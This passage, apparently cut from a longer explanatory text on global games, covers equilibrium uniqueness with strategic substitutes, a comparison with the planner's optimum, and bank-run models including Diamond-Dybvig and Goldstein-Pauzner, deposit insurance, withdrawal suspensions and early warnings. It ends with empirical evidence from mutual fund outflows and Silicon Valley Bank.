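Good public news lowers the threshold by 0.15. Only a third of this comes from what people learn about θ, and the rest comes from what they learn about other people. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the total effect to the effect of learning about θ the publicity multiplier, and suggest that it explains why financial markets seem to overreact to central banks' announcements. They also cite Michael Chwe's research on advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they do for smaller audiences. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay this premium sell goods that people want partly because others have them,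 such as computers or beer, rather than goods like batteries.

When public information is precise enough, the multiplier grows without limit and the single equilibrium breaks up. In this notation, Morris and Shin's condition for a unique equilibrium at every y is

- r² × (σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

For the market with σ = 0.1, the condition holds if τ is above about 0.11. If τ is 0.05 and y is −0.2, there are three equilibria, in which traders open when they expect θ to be above roughly −0.4, −0.2 or 0. This resembles the case in which everyone knows θ, because each trader is quite sure of roughly what the others believe.

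Because τ appears to the fourth power and σ only squared, private signals have to improve much faster than public ones to keep the equilibrium unique. If the public error halves, the private error must fall to about a quarter of its size. Morris and Shin let both errors shrink in this proportion and show that the public signal y still affects the threshold, even though players end up ignoring it when they estimate θ. A bad public estimate makes each player think that the others' signals are slightly worse than her own, which is enough to make her cautious.

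*Similarity of Information in Games* separates the two roles of shared information by making players' signals more alike without making any player better informed about θ. With complements, every symmetric equilibrium survives this change and new ones can appear, because a player whose signal leads her to act now expects more of the others to have signals that lead them to act too. In congestion games, such as the lake, the set of symmetric equilibria shrinks. Similarity must be measured by what a player believes about the others after seeing her own signal, because the overall correlation between signals can rise while players with middling signals become less confident that others will act as they do.

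Players may also not know how precise their signals are. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) studies players who judge each action by its worst case over a range of possible precisions. The safe action's payoff is the same at every precision, so the doubt makes players cautious, and they use the highest of the thresholds that the different precisions would give. In the market, with y = 0 and τ = 0.2, traders would open above −0.35 if they knew that σ was 0.1 and above −0.21 if they knew that it was 0.01. If they knew only that σ was between 0.01 and 0.1, they would open only above −0.21. Ui reports that an earlier experiment with Kawagoe supported this result.

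### Why the argument weakens when the externality is negative

On the lake, the threshold of 0.2 comes from the same calculation. A person with a signal of 0.2 expects half the others to fish, so she expects to earn 0.2 − 0.4 × ½, which is zero. For the threshold to be an equilibrium, however, people with better signals must want to fish. A better signal means that θ is probably higher, which encourages them to fish. It also means that more of the others have signals above 0.2 and will fish, which encourages them if r is positive but discourages them if r is negative.

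To see which effect is stronger, go back to uniform noise with no public information, and compare a person exactly at the threshold with one whose signal is higher by a small amount d. The second person expects θ to be higher by d. Her range of possible states, which is 2ε wide, is also higher by d. It therefore loses a slice of width d at the bottom, where nobody fishes, and gains one at the top, where everybody does. Each slice had a probability of d/2ε, so she expects A to be higher by d/2ε, and this costs her |r|d/2ε. Her expected payoff changes by

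- d − |r|d/2ε

which is not negative only if

- 2ε ≥ |r|

Further from the threshold, the expected A changes more slowly with the signal, so if the condition holds, everyone above the threshold wants to fish and everyone below it wants to stay ashore.

On the lake, ε must therefore be at least 0.2. If it is 0.1, a person with a signal of 0.25 expects 72% of the others to fish and would lose about 0.04 by joining them. A person with a signal of 0.15 expects only 28% to fish and would gain about 0.04 by joining them. The people who are supposed to fish would therefore want to stay ashore, and vice versa.

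The condition is related to the case in which everyone knows θ, where the share that fishes rises gradually from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 0.4, a distance of |r|. When people use a threshold, the share rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2ε. If ε is 0.2, the two shares coincide, and the noise spreads people out just enough to produce the right number of boats in every state. If the noise is smaller, a threshold sends out too many boats at once, so people would have to behave less predictably. For instance, if everyone with a signal x between 0 and 0.4 fished with probability x/0.4, the number of boats would again be right, except in states close to 0 or 0.4.

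The limit on |r| is almost the same when the noise is normally distributed. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games*, analyse a game in which x is the player's own benefit from acting, rather than a signal, and nobody knows the population's average benefit. If there is no prior information about that average, a threshold equilibrium exists only if |r| is at most 3.54 standard deviations of the benefits. For uniform noise, the limit of 2ε equals 3.46 standard deviations.

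Iterated elimination needs even more noise. On the lake, people with signals above 0.4 always fish and people with signals below 0 never do. In the next round, unlike in the market, knowing that some people will certainly fish makes a person with a middling signal more cautious, and knowing that some will certainly stay ashore makes her bolder. Elimination then narrows the undecided range to a single point only if ε is at least |r|, which is twice the noise that a threshold equilibrium requires. (Morris and Shin's limit for normally distributed benefits is 1.77 standard deviations, also half their limit for a threshold equilibrium.) If ε is 0.25, elimination stops with signals between 0.01 and 0.39 undecided, although 0.2 is an equilibrium threshold. A person can still reasonably believe that the others will fish on almost any signal above 0, in which case she will stay ashore unless her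 signal is almost 0.4, or that they will stay ashore unless their signals are almost 0.4, in which case she will fish on almost any signal above 0.

The effect of public information also differs here, and it depends on whether x is a benefit or a signal. If people differ in their benefits, precise knowledge of the average makes a threshold equilibrium easier to sustain with substitutes. A person then learns nothing new about the others from her own benefit, so a higher benefit only gives her more reason to act. Elimination also works for somewhat stronger substitutes, up to 2.51 standard deviations instead of 1.77. With complements, the same knowledge makes uniqueness harder to obtain. But if x is a signal of a common θ, precise public information makes elimination fail for any negative r, however close to zero, because everyone has almost the same estimate of θ and little is left to separate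 those who should act from those who should not.

In their earlier survey, Morris and Shin conclude more generally that if the payoff gap at the threshold state falls with A over any part of A's range, some noise distribution will destroy the threshold equilibrium. The equilibrium can still survive such a fall if the noise is regular, as with the normal distribution, and the gap changes sign only once, from negative to positive, as A rises. The lake does not meet this condition, and neither does any place that people avoid both when it is empty and when it is packed.

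### Unequal players

Substitutes are easier to handle with a few players who differ from one another. Suppose two shopkeepers are each deciding whether to open in a small village. The first pays a lower rent, so she earns θ + 0.05 if she opens alone, while the second earns θ if she opens alone. If both open, each earns 0.4 less. When both know θ and it is between 0 and 0.35, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which only the first opens and one in which only the second does.

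Now suppose each of them gets a private signal with very little noise. For θ between −0.05 and 0, the second shopkeeper should never open, so the first should. The elimination starts from these states. If the second shopkeeper's signal is just above 0, she thinks the first quite likely has a signal below 0 and will open, so she stays out. This makes it safe for the first to open on slightly higher signals, which keeps the second out on slightly higher signals still, and so on. The first shopkeeper ends up with a threshold of −0.05 and the second with one of 0.4. If their rents were equal, there would be no states in which only one of them had a reason to open, and nothing would determine which of them should stay out.

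Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem covers this example because renaming one shopkeeper's actions turns it into a game with complements. Neary showed that renaming fails when three or more players all affect one another, so such games need a separate proof. Harrison gave one in a working paper, *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, for any number of players with two actions each, if the players can be ordered and the ranges of states in which their choices are obvious overlap. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2021), in a later paper with the same title, proved that if payoffs are unequal, vanishing noise selects a single equilibrium. Each player has her own threshold, and payoff differences determine the order of the thresholds.

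A game can have only one equilibrium even if careful reasoning need not lead players to it. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2015), in *A dominance solvable global game with strategic substitutes*, noted that nobody had obtained uniqueness for substitutes by iterated elimination of dominated strategies, which made the equilibrium less convincing. They gave a condition under which elimination works for three players. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, found a condition that also covers games in which some players want to do what others do and some want to do the opposite. Roughly, each player's equilibrium action must be best for her even if she thinks it fairly unlikely that all the others will play theirs. The condition is stricter with more players, because each of N players can count on only a 1 in N chance that all her opponents have lower signals than she does. It is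 easier to meet if groups of opponents share the same signal.

None of these results replaces the condition 2ε ≥ |r| for a large population of identical people. In the village, the difference in rents determines who opens, and the noise must be small compared with that difference. On the lake, people differ only through the noise, so it must be large enough.

### Comparison with the best outcome

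In the market, each trader earns θ + 0.4 if all open and nothing by staying at home, so all are better off opening whenever θ is above −0.4. With a little noise in their signals, they open only when θ is above −0.2. At θ = −0.3, everybody stays at home, though each would earn 0.1 if all opened. If everyone knew θ, all opening would be one of two equilibria there. The theory of global games removes the uncertainty about which equilibrium will occur, but in half of the range with two equilibria it selects the worse one.

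In equilibrium, too many people fish on the lake. When θ is between 0 and 0.4, the population's total earnings are A(θ − 0.4A), which are highest when A is θ/0.8, half the equilibrium share. At θ = 0.1, a quarter of the population fishes and earns nothing, whereas if only an eighth fished, each boat would earn 0.05.

The same comparison works for thresholds. When the player at the threshold acts, she changes the payoff of everybody else who acts by r. Since she expects half the population to act, her total effect on others is r/2, which she ignores. A planner who could choose everyone's threshold would count this effect and set the threshold at −r instead of −r/2. With general payoffs, where acting has an externality of e₁ on those who act and e₀ on those who do not, the players' threshold is −(e₁ − e₀)/2 and the planner's is −e₁. The table applies these formulas to the four games from the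 first section, with θ uncertain. For the two games with substitutes, the formulas require enough noise for a threshold equilibrium.

| Risky action | e₁ | e₀ | Players' threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a messaging app | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Getting vaccinated | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Driving after a blizzard | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Carrying a weapon | −1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

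The players' threshold is below zero for complements and above zero for substitutes. The planner's threshold is below zero if the externality helps those who act and above zero if it harms them. The two thresholds differ by (e₁ + e₀)/2, the average of the two externalities. Players therefore act too rarely when that average is positive and too often when it is negative.

Players might do better if they could talk before choosing. Morris and Shin consider two players whose actions are complements and who can announce their signals but cannot prove them. They add a small amount, which may be negative, to each player's payoff if the other one acts, whatever she does herself. This is the externality from the previous section, so it does not change either player's incentive to act. If the amount is zero or negative, honest announcements are an equilibrium, and the two players act whenever acting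 together is best for both. If it is positive, each player wants the other to act even when she intends to stay out herself, so she has a reason to exaggerate her signal, and complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

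## Bank runs: how withdrawals by some depositors push others to withdraw

A bank lets its depositors withdraw at any time, but lends most of their money to borrowers who take years to repay it. If many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to call in or sell loans at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. Each withdrawal therefore gives the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw too, and a bank with good loans can fail because its depositors expect it to fail.

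### A sound bank with two equilibria

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model. Each person deposits one unit of money in a bank, which invests it. The investment pays R, which is more than 1, if it runs for two periods, but returns only the original unit if the bank stops it after the first. After the first period, some depositors learn that they need their money at once, while the others can wait. Nobody can see which kind another depositor is.

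People who invest on their own get 1 if they turn out to need the money early and R if they don't. If they dislike risk enough, they would give up part of R to get more than 1 when they need the money early. A bank can arrange this by promising r₁ > 1 to everyone who withdraws early and dividing whatever is left at the end among those who wait.

Suppose each depositor puts in 1, the bank's investment returns R = 3 per unit if held to maturity, and the bank promises r₁ = 1.2 to anyone who withdraws early. A quarter of depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, the bank pays out 0.3 per depositor. The remaining 0.7 grows to 2.1, which gives 2.8 to each of the three quarters who waited. That is more than 1.2, so nobody who can wait wants to withdraw, and this is an equilibrium. But if everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay 1.2 only to the first five sixths of the queue,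 and anyone who waits gets nothing. Everyone then does best by joining the queue, so a run is also an equilibrium. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once more than three quarters of depositors withdraw.

The bank's investment is safe in this model, so a run can start without bad news about the bank. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a poor earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots could set one off, provided that people expect others to react. A run leaves depositors worse off than if the bank had never existed, because they get an uncertain payment averaging 1 instead of the certain payment of at least 1 they would have had on their own. A bank that promised only 1 for early withdrawals would be safe from runs, but its depositors would do no better than on their own.

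### Staying as the risky action

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not determine which equilibrium will occur. A global game can do so if depositors are unsure how sound the bank is. Let staying be the risky action, so that A is the share of depositors who stay, and suppose that

- payoff of staying = θ − κ(1 − A)
- payoff of withdrawing = 0

Here θ is what a depositor gains by staying when everyone else stays, and the bank is sound if θ is positive. The number κ, which stood for collateral in the previous section, is now what a depositor loses by staying when everyone else withdraws.

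Here e₁ is κ and e₀ is zero. Staying helps the others who stay and withdrawing harms them, but the actions are complements whether we count the depositors who stay or those who withdraw.

By the reasoning of the previous section, a depositor at the threshold expects half of the others to withdraw, so she expects θ − κ/2 from staying. She gets 0 from withdrawing, so the threshold is κ/2. If κ is 0.4, depositors withdraw whenever their signal is below 0.2. Those with signals between 0 and 0.2 believe that the bank is sound and leave anyway. At θ = 0.1, depositors with precise signals all withdraw and get 0, although each would have gained 0.1 if all had stayed.

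If κ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.05 and the range of needless withdrawals shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. At θ = 0.1, all depositors now keep their money in the bank. The bank is only as sound as before, but withdrawals do less damage, perhaps because the bank holds more cash or loans that are easier to sell.

Regulators can therefore reduce runs by changing what banks own and owe. *Optimal Bank Regulation In the Presence of Credit and Run Risk* (Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis, 2019) models depositors who decide whether to run by comparing what the bank could raise at once with what it has promised them. In the model, bankers do not bear the full cost of failure, so they take too many deposits and hold too few liquid assets. Minimum requirements for the bank's own capital and for liquid assets both reduce the risk of a run, but regulators need a third policy, such as a deposit subsidy, to bring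 total lending to the right level.

### When more withdrawals make withdrawing less attractive

The simplified payoffs leave out the queue. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, include the queue and make the investment risky. The investment pays R with a probability p that rises with θ, and otherwise pays nothing. Each depositor sees a private signal of θ with uniform noise. Depositors who need their money early always withdraw, while patient depositors choose whether to withdraw or wait.

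As long as the bank can pay everyone who asks, a depositor who withdraws gets r₁, and one who stays gets R(1 − r₁(1 − A))/A if the investment succeeds. If withdrawals exceed what the bank has, those who stay get nothing, and each depositor who tries to withdraw gets r₁ with probability 1/(r₁(1 − A)). The table shows the average payments for the earlier example when the investment has a 60% chance of success.

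| Share who stay (A) | Average from staying | Average from withdrawing | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| 1/2 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 3/8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.72 | 1.20 | −0.48 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 1.20 | −1.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The incentive to withdraw is strongest when five-sixths of depositors withdraw, which is just enough to use up the bank's money. If more withdraw, those who stay still get nothing, but each person withdrawing is less likely to be paid because more people are competing for the same sum.

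Staying always has a positive externality, but who benefits depends on whether the bank has run out of money. As long as the bank has money, one more person who stays helps the others who stay, so e₁ is positive, e₀ is zero, and the actions are complements. After the money has run out, one more person who stays helps only those in the queue, so e₁ is zero, e₀ is positive, and the actions are substitutes.

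Goldstein and Pauzner describe bank runs as having one-sided strategic complementarity. When staying is better than withdrawing, its advantage grows as more depositors stay, but this doesn't always hold when withdrawing is better.

### Why there is still only one threshold

The usual proof of a unique outcome requires actions to be strategic complements throughout, so Goldstein and Pauzner had to find another. They begin with the extreme states. If the investment is very unlikely to succeed, patient depositors withdraw whatever the others do. If it is extremely good, they assume that the bank can stop it early and still get R, so withdrawals no longer harm those who stay, and patient depositors always stay. An outside investor willing to buy such a bank would have the same effect. Both ranges of states can be tiny, but without the second, a run in every state would also be an equilibrium.

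Suppose all patient depositors withdraw when their signals fall below the same threshold. A depositor whose signal is exactly at the threshold considers every number of withdrawals equally likely, from only those who need the money to everyone. If the threshold and her signal rise by the same amount, she expects the same number of withdrawals as before but thinks better of the investment, so staying becomes more attractive. She prefers to withdraw if the threshold is in the worst range of signals and to stay if it is in the best, and there is exactly one threshold in between at which she is indifferent.

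The comparison of neighbouring signals used for the lake in the previous section also shows that this threshold is an equilibrium. Compared with a depositor at the threshold, one with a slightly lower signal replaces some possible states in which all patient depositors stay, and staying is better, with states in which they all withdraw, and withdrawing is better. She therefore prefers to withdraw. This argument works for the bank as long as the payoff gap changes sign only once as A rises.

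The proof must also rule out equilibria without a threshold, in which patient depositors stay on some signals and withdraw on some higher ones. In such an equilibrium, a depositor would be indifferent at two signals, and everyone would withdraw on the signals in between. The depositor at the lower signal faces worse states, and at least as many withdrawals at each matching point in her range of possible states. Where staying is better, both differences make it less attractive, a step that uses one-sided complementarity. Where withdrawing is better, extra withdrawals might shrink its advantage by lengthening the queue. With uniform noise, however, the number of withdrawals changes at least as fast across the upper depositor's range as across the lower one's. The lower depositor must therefore give at least as much weight to each number of withdrawals at which withdrawing is better. She can't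 be indifferent if the upper depositor is, so no such equilibrium exists.

This last step depends on the noise being uniform. Frankel (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games*, finds that for general noise there is a unique equilibrium among those with a threshold, as long as the payoff gap, once positive, never becomes negative at a higher A.

### How a higher promise leads to more runs

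Because the threshold is unique, Goldstein and Pauzner could calculate how likely a run is and how this depends on the early payment r₁. The next table gives these probabilities for the example, with R = 3 and a quarter of depositors needing their money early. For simplicity, depositors care only about average payments, signals are very precise, and the investment's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

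| Early payment (r₁) | Patient depositors withdraw even if the others stay | A run occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | below a 33% chance of success | below 33% |
| 1.05 | below 36% | below 44% |
| 1.10 | below 38% | below 53% |
| 1.20 | below 43% | below 74% |

If the bank promises 1, runs occur exactly when stopping the investment is the better choice, which is when its chance of returning 3 is below one-third. With a promise of 1.2, runs occur in 74% of cases. In 31% of cases, the bank fails even though patient depositors would have stayed if they had expected one another to stay. Goldstein and Pauzner call these runs panic-based. θ determines whether they happen, but only through its effect on what depositors expect of one another.

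When a bank promises a higher payment for early withdrawal, withdrawing pays more and less is left for those who stay. Each depositor also knows that the others have become more willing to withdraw. The higher payment also discourages withdrawal because the bank runs out of money sooner and more people in the queue get nothing, but Goldstein and Pauzner prove that this effect is weaker than the others when signals are precise.

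The promise is still worth making if depositors dislike risk. Raising r₁ slightly above 1 gives a real benefit to people who need their money early, while the additional runs at first stop only investments that were barely worth continuing. Goldstein and Pauzner conclude that the best promise is lower than it would be without runs, but still above 1 if very bad states are not too common. Elamin finds in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment* that a contract of this form is best only if depositors' marginal utility at zero, the value they put on a first small amount of money when they have none, is low enough. Otherwise, a better contract also insures patient depositors against failure of the investment and might not be vulnerable to runs at all.

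### Deposit insurance

Insurance reduces the loss that withdrawals cause to depositors who stay. In the simplified example with κ = 0.4, a guarantee that covers half of this loss reduces κ to 0.2 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. A full guarantee reduces e₁ to zero, and depositors then stay whenever they believe the bank is sound.

Diamond and Dybvig show how a government could pay for this without outside money. If 60% of depositors withdraw from the bank that promises 1.2, the government taxes each of them 0.2 and returns the money to the bank. The withdrawals then cost the bank 0.6 in total. The other 0.4 stays invested and grows to 1.2, which gives 3 to each of the 40% who waited. A patient depositor gets more by waiting whatever the others do, so nobody runs and the government never collects the tax. The tax moves the cost of excess withdrawals onto those who withdraw. A bank cannot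 do the same because it pays people in the order they arrive and cannot take money back if too many withdraw.

Goldstein and Pauzner expect an insured bank to promise too much for early withdrawals because it does not bear the full cost of a run. Diamond and Dybvig warn that insurance may also affect how much risk managers take with the loans, and expect that it would have to come with regulation. Depositors must also believe that the government will pay, and Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, note that deposit insurance might not always be credible.

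### Suspending withdrawals

A bank can also limit the damage by closing its counters after a certain share of depositors have withdrawn. In Diamond and Dybvig's example, any limit between a quarter and three quarters of depositors works. Those who need their money can still get it, and enough remains that waiting pays more than the 1.2 from withdrawing early, even if the limit is reached. Patient depositors then have no reason to withdraw, so the bank never has to close its counters.

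A limit on withdrawals prevents panic completely when the investment is safe and the bank knows how many people will need their money. If θ is uncertain, a limit reduces panic without removing it. In the simplified example with κ = 0.4, suppose the bank stops paying after half of its depositors have withdrawn, and those it turns away get the same as those who stayed. The loss from staying then never exceeds 0.2, and with precise signals the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. If the bank stops paying after a quarter have withdrawn, the threshold falls to about 0.08.

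If the number of people with urgent needs is also uncertain, a low limit on withdrawals will sometimes leave some of them without money. Diamond and Dybvig prove that in that case a bank that pays people in order of arrival can't share risk perfectly, because it must pay the first in line before it knows how many will follow. The bank also can't tell whether a long queue reflects real needs or fear. *Preventing Bank Runs* (Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum, 2014) proposes giving depositors a reason to report whether they believe a run is under way, and making the suspension of withdrawals depend on their answers.

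Some officials defend temporary suspensions on other grounds, saying that a pause lets people calm down. *Managing Overreaction During a Run* (Machado 2023) tests this argument in a model with payoffs like those of the simplified example, in which investors overreact to news at first and become rational after a while. After bad public news, most investors are too pessimistic, and a pause makes investors more hopeful on average. But the investors close to the threshold had private signals good enough to outweigh the bad public news, so they are too optimistic, and a pause makes some of them decide to run. Such suspensions therefore make runs larger in bad times and smaller in good times.

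### Warning depositors in time

Public disclosure can change what depositors believe about θ and A without changing the payoffs, and its timing matters a great deal. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) illustrates the importance of timing with two players, who can here be two large depositors.

The bank is doomed with probability 10%, safe with probability 10%, and otherwise fragile, meaning it fails if either depositor withdraws. Withdrawing now pays 1, while staying pays 2 if the bank survives and 0 if it fails. A depositor who waits and withdraws later still gets 1 if the bank survives, but 0.95 if it fails.

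Suppose a regulator announces at the start that the bank is not doomed. Each depositor then thinks the bank is safe with probability 1/9. If she expects the other depositor to withdraw, staying is worth only 2/9 to her, so she withdraws too. Announcing the exact state would not prevent a run either, because both depositors withdrawing is an equilibrium when everyone knows the bank is fragile.

Basak and Zhou's regulator instead promises to issue an alert a little later if and only if the bank is certain to fail by then, either because it would have failed anyway or because it was fragile and a depositor has already withdrawn. The two depositors can then reason as follows.

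1. Waiting and then withdrawing whatever happens is worse than withdrawing now. Staying after an alert is pointless. Anyone who waits will therefore follow the alert, withdrawing if it comes and staying if it doesn't.
2. A depositor who waits gets 2 with a probability of at least 10%, because a safe bank never triggers an alert. Otherwise she gets at least 0.95. Even if she is certain that the other will withdraw at once, she expects 1.055, which is more than the 1 she would get by withdrawing now.

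Both depositors wait, and the bank fails only if it was doomed. If there is no alert, each depositor learns that the bank can still survive, and knows that the other has waited and will therefore keep her money in the bank.

The alert must reflect withdrawals as well as the bank's initial state. If it revealed only whether the bank was bound to fail from the start, a depositor who waited could receive no alert and then lose everything because the other depositor had already withdrawn. Depositors must also lose little by waiting, which is a problem if a bank can fail within hours. Basak and Zhou respond that an alert can come before the trouble does. In their bank-run model, depositors know that a shock is coming, such as defaults in some industry, but not when, and the bank cannot fail before it arrives.

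Suppose the shock is equally likely to arrive on any of the next 90 days, and the bank fails at that point if at least a share θ of depositors have withdrawn. Withdrawing in time pays 1, and staying pays 1.1 if the bank survives. Anyone still in the bank when it fails gets 0.5. Like the lenders in the previous section, a depositor at the threshold with a very precise signal believes the bank will survive with probability θ. Without an alert, she stays if 1.1θ + 0.5(1 − θ) is more than 1, which requires θ to be above 0.83. With an alert on day 2, she is caught in a failure only if the shock arrives in the first two days. Her expected payoff if the bank fails then rises from 0.5 to 0.989, and she waits if θ is above 0.10.

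| Alert | The bank fails if θ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.83 |
| Day 9 | 0.33 |
| Day 2 | 0.10 |
| Day 1 | 0.05 |

If every depositor also believes the bank has at least a 10% chance of surviving any number of withdrawals, an alert before day 2 prevents panic completely. Depositors can wait longer if they are more confident in the bank, earn more by staying, or would lose less if it failed. Deposit insurance reduces that loss, so it gives a regulator more time to prepare an alert.

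Basak and Zhou compare the alert to stress tests, in which regulators check whether banks could survive a hypothetical shock. For the first American stress test, regulators announced the procedure in February 2009 and published the results in May. For a test to work like the alert, a pass must mean that the bank, despite the withdrawals so far, can survive the coming shock if no one else withdraws.

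The method may fail if the shock has already arrived, because a run can then bring the bank down at once and depositors may not be willing to wait for an alert. A mistaken alert makes everyone withdraw and can cause the failure it predicts. If alerts often fail to come when they should, they are not worth waiting for. Depositors may also act on new information of their own, so the regulator has to schedule another alert each time such information arrives.

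The argument also depends on withdrawals being irreversible. In Koh and colleagues' model, people can switch between staying and leaving, but only at random moments. An authority releases no information as long as enough people stay. If too many leave, it releases information that will probably make the rest slightly more confident, but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. It repeats this until staying is again the best choice. Because people expect the authority to step in, they have no reason to start leaving, so it never has to release anything.

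## Evidence from withdrawals at investment funds and banks

Many depositors may leave a bank in the same week because each fears what the others will do, or because all have heard the same bad news. The simplified bank of the previous section shows why these causes are hard to tell apart. Depositors with precise signals withdraw if θ is below κ/2, where κ is the loss from staying when everyone else leaves. If κ were zero, they would have no reason to fear one another's withdrawals, but they would still withdraw if θ were below 0. In both cases, depositors leave weak banks together. The cases differ only when θ is between 0 and κ/2, and researchers cannot observe θ.

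People act alike when they see the same news, so similar behavior alone doesn't show that their payoffs depend on what others do. Researchers have instead compared institutions with different values of κ, or tried to work out after a failure what θ had been.

### Funds with assets that are hard to sell

*Payoff complementarities and financial fragility* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2010) compares American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares. Investors can withdraw on any day at that day's closing value. The fund usually sells assets to pay them only afterwards, so most of the cost of selling falls on the investors who stay. Using earlier estimates of trading costs, Chen and colleagues calculate that those who stay lose about 0.4% when investors withdraw a fifth of a fund's money in a month, which happens in about one month in twenty.

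Withdrawals cause a larger loss for investors who stay if the fund's assets are illiquid, meaning hard to sell quickly without a loss. During the period of the study, trading cost about 0.3% to 0.5% for shares of large American companies and 1% to 2% for shares of the smallest. Suppose a fund must sell an extra λ dollars' worth of shares to raise a dollar. If a fraction A of the money stays, each dollar that stays loses λ(1 − A)/A. Suppose also that half of the money belongs to people who consider leaving. If their signals are precise, they leave unless they expect the fund to beat their alternatives by about 0.2% when λ is 0.5%, or by about 0.8% when λ is 2%.

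A fund that has done well attracts new money and can use it to pay investors who leave, so their withdrawals impose no cost on those who stay. Chen and colleagues could therefore test a more specific prediction, that fear that others will withdraw matters only after poor performance.

They studied 4,393 share funds from 1995 to 2005 and classed 1,227 as illiquid, mainly because these funds bought shares in smaller companies or in a single foreign country. They measured each fund's performance by its average monthly return over the past six months, adjusted for movements in the whole market.

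| Funds | Monthly performance below which more money leaves than arrives | Extra money lost for each further percentage point of underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | −1.6% | 0.27% of assets |
| Illiquid | −0.8% | 0.41% of assets |

Illiquid funds start to lose money to withdrawals at a higher level of performance than liquid funds do, as we would expect if investors have a higher threshold for staying, and they lose it faster. The two groups look much alike when performance is good. The first column is less certain than the second, because its curves clearly differ only for about the worst 4% of observations.

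The effect is small in absolute terms, since the data come mostly from calm periods. Illiquid funds also protect themselves by holding more cash than other funds, and they were more likely to adopt redemption fees after American regulators formalised the rules for such fees in 2005. Investors who leave pay the fee to the fund, much as depositors who withdraw pay the tax that Diamond and Dybvig proposed for banks.

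Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found a similar pattern in funds that hold corporate bonds. Investors withdraw money from these funds more readily after bad performance if the funds' bonds are illiquid, and also if the whole market is illiquid. The funds' rules may explain only part of this, because people who own illiquid bonds directly also lose when others sell.

### Why a large investor changes the incentive

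A large investor can prevent some of the withdrawals she fears by staying in the fund, whereas a small investor can do nothing about them. If the large investor holds half of the fund, she knows that at most half of the money can leave as long as she stays. Small investors know this too, so they can count on her to be less easily frightened.

With the simplified payoffs, suppose κ is 0.4 and all investors have equally precise signals with very little noise. Without a large investor, the threshold is 0.2. If one investor holds a share b = 1/2 of the money, the threshold falls to 0.15.

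1. A small investor at the threshold expects half of the other small investors to leave, which is a quarter of the fund. She thinks the large investor will leave with a probability of 25%, which adds an expected 12.5% of the fund.
2. The large investor at the threshold expects three quarters of the small investors to leave, which is 37.5% of the fund.
3. Both therefore expect withdrawals of 37.5%, which costs a person who stays 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. Each is indifferent when θ is 0.15.

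When one investor holds a share b of the money, the threshold is κ(1 − b²)/2. A share of one tenth lowers the threshold by 1%, and a share of three quarters lowers it by about 56%.

Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing funds in which institutions owned more than 75% of the assets with funds in which they owned less than 25%. In the funds with low institutional ownership, illiquidity increased outflows per point of underperformance by 0.20% of assets. In the funds with high institutional ownership, the increase was only 0.02%, which is indistinguishable from zero, but this estimate is imprecise because there were fewer of these funds. If the two groups are treated as independent, the estimates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so the comparison supports the theory but is not conclusive.

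### Other explanations for the fund results

Chen and colleagues tested whether poor returns are more likely to continue in illiquid funds, which would give investors a good reason to leave whatever the others did. After removing months that followed large withdrawals, they found that performance was not significantly more persistent in illiquid funds. They also examined 142 closed-end funds, whose investors can sell their shares to other people but cannot take money out of the fund. Among these, returns were more persistent in the liquid funds, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right.

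Illiquid funds might also attract investors who react faster to any bad news. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked only at large investors' money. Large investors reacted more strongly to poor performance in illiquid funds than in liquid ones when small investors dominated the fund, but not when other large investors did. Bad news alone can't easily explain why their reaction depended on who else held the fund. However, in funds dominated by small investors, the difference between illiquid and liquid funds is significant only at the 10% level.

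Finally, the theory requires withdrawals to reduce a fund's later returns. After a month in which an illiquid fund lost at least 5% of its money to withdrawals, its return the next month was 0.13 percentage points lower than its past returns would predict. Chen and colleagues found no such effect for liquid funds.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had put much of its money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. They had asked for about $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

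American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. Insurance lowers the threshold for staying, so a bank with so few insured deposits has a high threshold even if its bonds are no worse than other banks'.

People who run on a bank today usually wire their money elsewhere, and the Federal Reserve operates one of the systems that carry these transfers. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records from that system to find banks with abnormal outflows, including banks that survived and banks that are not publicly traded. They identified 22 runs in March 2023, although only two of the banks failed. Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the highly unusual outflows lasted only two days, Friday 10 March and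 Monday 13 March. Over the weekend between them, the government promised to repay all depositors of the two failed banks.

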